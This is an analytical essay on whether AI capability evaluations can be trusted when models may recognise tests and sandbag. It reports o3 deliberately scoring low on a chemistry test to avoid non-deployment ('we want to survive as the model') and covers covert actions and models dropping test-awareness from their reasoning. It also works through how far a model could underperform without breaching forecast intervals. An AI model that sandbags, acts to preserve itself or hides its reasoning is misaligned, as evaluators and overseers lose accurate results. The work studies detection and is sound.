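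A poor score on a general benchmark is a good reason to distrust a team's elicitation, but a good score is only weak evidence that the team's cyber or biology result is close to the model's limit. A more direct check, which METR also recommends, is to have a second team try to raise the score on the dangerous-capability test itself. If a capable second team spends several weeks and raises the score from 20 to only 22 per cent, the first team probably missed little. If the score rises to 45 per cent, the original result was not a safe basis for a decision, however well the first team did on general benchmarks.

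## Whether models perform differently when the result has consequences

Premise 4 (equal effort) is that a model performs as well as it can in both the routine test and the high-stakes one. A bad harness can lower any score, but a model that deliberately held back would lower the scores that could lead to restrictions on it, which are the ones where errors do the most harm. Students, by contrast, usually try harder when a test has consequences.

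### Recognising a test, reacting to stakes and holding back

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This alone would not stop low-stakes scores from predicting high-stakes ones. Most routine benchmarks also look like tests, so a model that recognised both kinds of evaluation and treated them alike would produce comparable scores. A gap appears only if the model responds to something that differs between them, such as a statement that a high score will block its release. Even then, the response may be an unintended effect of the wording rather than *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, whether the model does it unprompted or its developer arranges it.

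Models can recognise a test without changing what they do. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority. In fewer than 10 per cent of runs, the model wrote that the situation looked like a test, and it warned the investors about as often in those runs as in the others. The researchers suggest that it noticed the setting was artificial but did not work out what they were measuring, which would have left it with no particular behaviour to perform.

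Testers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, which is an imperfect record. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI examined "metagaming", its name for reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight that are not part of the task. During training, its o3 model increasingly referred to these with words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and the researchers had to read many transcripts to work out what the words meant. A keyword search could easily have missed them. Published rates of evaluation awareness therefore include only cases where the model wrote down its awareness and someone recognised it.

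### Changing the wording and nothing else

The cleanest way to test for an effect of stakes is to keep the task the same and change only what the model reads about it. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, did this with judges, which are models that mark other models' answers. Three judges labelled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and each of the others added a sentence about the model that had written the answers:

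- low scores would lead to its retraining
- low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown
- high scores would lead to its release to millions of users

The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest change came when a version of DeepSeek-R1 marked subtly harmful answers. It labelled 33.1 per cent of them unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3 per cent when told that high scores would lead to release, a difference of about 15 answers in 150. For openly harmful answers to the same prompts, the changes were smaller, from 5.3 percentage points more lenient to 2.7 points stricter.

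The judges generally also became more lenient when told that a high score meant release to millions of people. A judge that weighed the consequences should have become stricter, so they were probably reacting to the tone of the instructions. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences, but this method has the weakness that OpenAI's study exposed.

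The evidence for a general shift is somewhat weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons were lenient, but that count includes comparisons with no change. In at least three of those, the judge had labelled nothing unsafe at baseline, so it could not have become more lenient. The three sets of consequences are also compared with the same neutral baseline, so if that baseline was slightly strict by chance, all three would look lenient. None of the instructions added a sentence that did not mention consequences, so part of the effect could come from adding any sentence at all.

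These results concern how models mark answers and are not direct evidence of how well models perform when their own future is at stake. They still matter for forecasting because testers often use models as judges to mark open-ended answers. If testers tell a judge that the result will decide whether the model under test is released, the score could shift by several points without any change in that model.

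Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same problems in two wordings. One resembled an exam and asked the model to show its working, while the other resembled an everyday request and asked only for the answer. In the main mathematics comparison, with 50 runs per condition, the exam wording made the model's reasoning about 300 characters longer and raised accuracy by 2 points at the medium reasoning setting and 12 points at the high one.

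A difference of 12 points could be due to chance with so few runs. Four similar comparisons with 24 runs per condition gave changes between −12.5 and +8.3 points, and with 24 runs a single answer is worth about 4 points. The two wordings also differed in whether they asked for working, which can help a model by itself. The experiment is good evidence that exam wording changes the style of an answer, but it doesn't settle whether exam wording changes accuracy enough to affect a forecast.

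In another of their experiments, the instructions praised either caution or confidence. At the high reasoning setting, the model answered 19 of 24 questions correctly when the instructions praised caution and 16 when they praised confidence. At the medium setting, it answered 15 correctly in both cases. It gave four confident wrong answers when the instructions praised caution and eight when they praised confidence. That difference would matter on a test that penalises wrong answers more heavily than admissions of uncertainty, even if the model's knowledge were the same in both cases.

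Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried ten kinds of encouragement and discouragement on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The encouragements included a promised reward of $1,000, threats of punishment and appeals to purpose. Encouragement had mixed effects on performance that varied by model, while discouragement reliably made performance worse.

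This pattern differs from the human one, in which payment tends to raise scores on tests that don't otherwise count. One possible reason is that models already work at close to full effort by default, so encouragement can raise their scores less than discouragement can lower them. A simpler explanation is that the models were following instructions. One of the discouraging messages included the phrase "there is no point in trying hard", which a model may take as permission to do less. The size of the effect is uncertain because the five models are old by the standards of late 2026 and a judge model scored their work. Testers should keep such remarks out of their prompts, and they probably can't make up for other problems by offering a model money.

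In one proposed check for dangerous knowledge, the tester asks each biosecurity question in two open-ended forms, one formal, like an exam, and one casual, like a message from an ordinary user. A model that tries equally hard on both should score about the same. In a trial, testers told three leading models to answer wrongly whenever a question looked like a pre-release test, and the models' accuracy was at least 50 per cent lower on the formal questions than on the casual ones. Without those instructions, the difference was negligible.

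The trial had to avoid multiple-choice questions because a list of options made the models suspect a test even when the wording was casual. Many routine benchmarks are multiple-choice, so models probably recognise those easily too. The check can catch a model that holds back only when it suspects a test, but it would miss one that held back on every question about a dangerous subject, because that model would do equally badly on both forms.

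### o3 and the chemistry test

None of these experiments found a model deliberately failing because of the consequences a high score would have for it. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did report such behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the wider project, which found that several companies' leading models took "covert actions", meaning they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task.

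LLMBase's *OpenAI releases anti scheming research results for AI models* recounts the best-known case. Researchers told o3 to do its best on a chemistry test, and the model then came across documentation stating that high-performing models would not be deployed. It reasoned that "we want to survive as the model" and that it therefore needed to score 50 per cent or less. It answered 4 of the 10 questions correctly.

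In its 2026 study, OpenAI reported how often the behaviour occurred in a test of this type, which a single transcript can't show. In this question-and-answer test, o3 learned that a score above a stated threshold would block its deployment. The released version of o3 underperformed in 10.8 per cent of samples, compared with 1.7 per cent for a version from late in its capability training, before any safety training.

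If a model scored 90 when it tried and 40 when it held back, and it held back in 10.8 per cent of runs, its average over many runs would be 84.6, only about 5 points lower. The individual scores would fall into two clusters that a tester could see. If the runs were independent, the chance of the model holding back in all of three runs would be about one in 800. Repeated runs therefore protect well against occasional sandbagging, but not at all against a model that holds back every time.

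The setting was also contrived. The researchers placed documentation stating an exact threshold where the model would find it, and the model knew it was being evaluated. Developers do not normally include a note about the consequences in a dangerous-capability test. However, their safety frameworks are public, so a model could learn from its training data that a high cyber score leads to restrictions. The experiment did not test whether any model makes that connection without help and acts on it.

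### Misunderstanding as an explanation

A model might score low on this kind of test because it misread the instructions. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on how to investigate such cases, argues that behaviour alone cannot establish bad intent, because confusion can produce the same action.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with an arithmetic version of the experiment. The documentation said that a model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would undergo "unlearning", training that removes its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 underperformed in 60.5 per cent of runs and o3 in 31.6 per cent. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that scores below 50 per cent had these consequences, the rate was about 1 per cent. The models could therefore do the arithmetic, and their low scores were a response to the rule.

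R1's reasoning suggested that it underperformed because it was unsure whether the user wanted it to do well or badly. The instructions said that the user wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and the documentation said that only models scoring 50 per cent or less would be deployed. R1 went back and forth, and sometimes concluded that the user wanted a low score. Singh and colleagues then changed the materials to make the user's wishes clearer. One version included a record of edits showing that the rule still applied but that the user had not meant the model to see it. With the changes combined, underperformance fell to 4.2 per cent for R1 and to zero for o3.

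This is strong evidence about R1. o3 is harder to judge, partly because outsiders cannot read its full reasoning, and Singh and colleagues are less confident about it. One of their changes also labelled the rule as only for developers, which a model could take as an instruction to ignore the rule.

The study's original team disagrees that confusion is enough to explain o3's behaviour. They tried seven wordings of the request, and o3 showed no significant underperformance with any of them when the stated consequence of a high score was trivial, such as an updated spreadsheet or lost points. It often underperformed when the consequences were more serious, including under wordings that never mentioned deployment. If o3 had simply taken any threshold for an instruction, it should have underperformed with the trivial consequences too. The most likely explanation is that confusion accounts for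 some of o3's low scores and the nature of the consequence for some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

The reason a model scores too low affects whether the problem will come back. Clearer instructions would fix a misunderstanding, but they would not stop a model from avoiding high scores because of their consequences. A tester who needs a score may not care about the reason, since the score is too low in either case.

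o3's rate of underperformance was 10.8 per cent in one experiment and 31.6 per cent in a similar one. This threefold difference presumably comes from details of the documents and instructions. Neither rate should be applied to other tests or used to estimate how often o3 would hold back in a real dangerous-capability test.

### Awareness in newer models

o3 is an old model by now, and evaluation awareness seems to be growing. Over part of o3's capability training, the share of samples in which it recognised a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. OpenAI has seen metagaming rise during more recent training runs too. An article by The Decoder on research into sandbagging notes that Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, showed models getting better at recognising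 test scenarios and adjusting their behaviour to them.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of how a model behaves, whereas premise 4 concerns tests of what it can do. On difficult engineering tasks, the rate at which o3 recognised alignment tests stayed at zero throughout the same training. This is only mildly reassuring, because those tasks were not alignment tests. The broader measure, how often o3 reasoned about graders and oversight, also rose on the engineering tasks.

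Awareness of being tested also makes sandbagging harder to measure. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* quotes o3's reasoning about a memo saying that models with high scores in AI research would not be deployed. The model concluded, "So it's a trap", and guessed that the memo was part of an alignment test. A model may answer honestly only because it recognizes the test, and the measured rate of sandbagging would then be too low.

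OpenAI and Apollo found a similar effect when they edited o3's reasoning. The model took covert actions more often when they removed its thoughts about being tested, and less often when they added such thoughts. They had also trained o3 to avoid covert actions, which cut the rate from 13 to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations. In conversations modelled on real use of ChatGPT, the same training cut deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods, but gives test awareness as one possible reason for the smaller improvement.

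After safety training, a model can also stop writing about being tested. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, this kind of reasoning, called metagaming, fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between late capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or to leave its thoughts about the test out of its written reasoning. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell which.

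Tests that give a model realistic requests in a simulated deployment might avoid part of the problem, because they should arouse less suspicion. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of public traffic. These rates are far lower than those from artificial tests, though they come from different models and can't be compared precisely. Realistic tests are easier to build for honesty or coding than for dangerous capabilities, because ordinary conversations rarely involve tasks like a 32-step attack on a company's network.

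Developers now commission outside assessments of these behaviours. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark that covered sandbagging and evaluation awareness. Apollo's July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol examined strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Because this finding is relative, it would also hold if all the models sandbagged at the same low rate, and forecasting requires knowing that rate.

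### Why selective underperformance breaks a forecast

People can make a current model sandbag, whether or not it would do so by itself. Experiments have shown that a model can score low on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. Developers could arrange this, and they have a reason to want that combination of results.

Any forecast of a model's cyber score from its routine scores relies on earlier models, in which high general scores went with high cyber scores because both reflected ability. If a new model underperforms only on the cyber test, its routine scores do not change, so the forecast will be too high. The forecast may still reflect the model's ability accurately, but the release decision depends on the test result. Adding routine benchmarks would not help, because their results would be consistent with one another and none would show how the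 model behaves on the cyber test.

### Training a model to show what it can do

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, hypothesizes that, with rare exceptions, if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, they can use existing training methods to get the model to do it. If this is right, testers can overcome sandbagging on checkable tasks without understanding the model's motives.

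*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this question. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Better prompts did not reliably restore the hidden performance, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did.

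The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a rise after training is weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. If 5 per cent of models sandbag, and training sharply raises the scores of all of these and a fifth of the honest ones, then out of 1,000 models, 50 sandbaggers and 190 honest models would show a sharp rise. Only about 21 per cent of the models with a sharp rise would be sandbaggers.

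This may not matter much for a release decision, because the developer can use the score after training without determining why the earlier one was lower. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task as a precaution. However, this training will sometimes make honest models look more capable than they are in ordinary use, which could lead to safeguards they did not need.

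One correct demonstration is easy to provide when someone can write it. The problem is harder when the model is better at the task than the people or systems checking its work. Ryd and colleagues studied this case in research reported by The Decoder. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90 per cent of the time when instructed to, then tried to restore its performance with help from much weaker models.

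They used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for those that the checker approves. The results depended heavily on how they combined the two:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Imitating answers from a weak model | 85 to 94% of full performance |
| Imitating answers from a very weak model | Only 40% in mathematics |
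| Imitating ten verified answers | 83 to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no recovery |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88 to 99%, even with the very weak model |

Reinforcement learning alone failed for two reasons. With a weak checker, the model earned rewards for convincing but wrong answers. With ten verified examples, it almost never tried a correct answer, so there was almost nothing to reward. Training the model first to imitate answers, even mediocre ones, disrupted its habit of answering wrongly. It then produced some correct answers that reinforcement learning could build on.

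These results support Carlsmith's hypothesis but also show where it might fail. One difficulty is that a research plan or a laboratory protocol takes much longer to check than a cyberattack. The failure of reinforcement learning also shows that a reward is not enough if the checker is easy to fool.

The problem is more serious if the model can tell training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues gave their model that ability and used the very weak checker, recovery fell from 88 to 36 per cent in mathematics and from 99 to 60 per cent in science. In some runs the model learned to answer correctly during training but went back to wrong answers afterwards. If the same shares applied to a cyber test with a threshold of 40, a model with a true score of 50 would score about 44 at 88 per cent recovery but 18 at 36 per cent, which would wrongly place it below the threshold.

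It is also unclear how far these results apply to a model that learned to sandbag by itself. In both studies, researchers used narrow training to make models underperform, and the resulting habit may be shallower and easier to remove than one a model develops by itself. The second study used short, single-step tasks. An agent working for hours on a research project could lower its result with one poor early choice, and a checker might never identify it. However, the team that trained gpt-oss-120b to underperform knew exactly which methods it would face, so the estimates of recovery should be somewhat conservative.

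### When the score falls short of the forecast

Routine scores can help check whether a model is making a full effort. Suppose they predict a cyber score of 60, with a 90 per cent interval of plus or minus 12 points, and the model scores 35. If forecast errors followed a bell curve, a shortfall of 25 points or more would happen by chance about once in 3,300 cases.

That figure implies too much certainty. Prediction intervals such as BenchPress's hold only on average across past models, and large errors are usually more common than a bell curve implies, especially for a model stronger than any in the data. A shortfall of this size still calls for an investigation, but a score of 47, just outside the interval, would not. A developer that runs 20 such comparisons has a 64 per cent chance of at least one score below its interval, even if every forecast is sound and the errors are independent.

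Sandbagging is only one of the possible causes of the low score, and each predicts a different response to further tests:

| Cause of the low cyber score | Better harness, refusals off | New routine test with unseen questions | Training on a few correct demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor setup | Cyber score rises | Still high | May rise a little |
| Inflated routine score | Still low | Lower, so the forecast falls | Still low |
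| Missing cyber knowledge | Still low | Still high | Rises little |
| Unfamiliar type of task | Still low | Still high | Rises sharply |
| Sandbagging | Probably still low | Still high | Rises sharply |

An honest model that is unfamiliar with a task can produce almost the same results as a model that is sandbagging, so it could fail the test that Taylor and colleagues used. To tell the two apart, a tester could give the model other unfamiliar tasks that are harmless. If it also does badly on those until someone shows it an example, unfamiliarity is the better explanation. If this pattern appears only on dangerous subjects, sandbagging becomes more likely.

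The absence of a mismatch between forecast and actual scores proves much less, because a model that underperformed on every test would not produce one. Suppose a model is capable of scoring 80 on routine tests and 60 on the cyber test, but it scores 55 and 35. If a routine score of 55 normally goes with a cyber score of 35, the forecast will look perfect. The developer might notice that the model is weak for the computing power spent on it, but would probably blame the training. Further training to raise the routine scores might then accidentally undo some of the underperformance.

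A model could also hold back by an amount too small to notice. In the first example, any score from 48 to 72 looks normal. If the threshold is 55 and the model's true score is 60, it can score 49 and fall below the threshold without looking abnormal. If its true score is 70, it hides 21 points by scoring 49. The check therefore limits how much a model can hide from its developer. Narrower forecast intervals would tighten that limit, which would help most near a threshold.

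The forecast for the next model will also be too low if earlier models all held back on cyber tests to a similar degree, because it is based on their scores. A developer can guard against this by training at least some of the older models on correct demonstrations and fitting the forecast to the scores they get afterward.

A second check is to compare versions of the same model. o3 underperformed far less often late in its capability training than at release. If a cyber score falls between two versions while the routine scores hold steady or rise, something other than ability has probably changed. Safety training also makes models refuse more requests, so the tester should switch refusals off in both versions before interpreting the fall.
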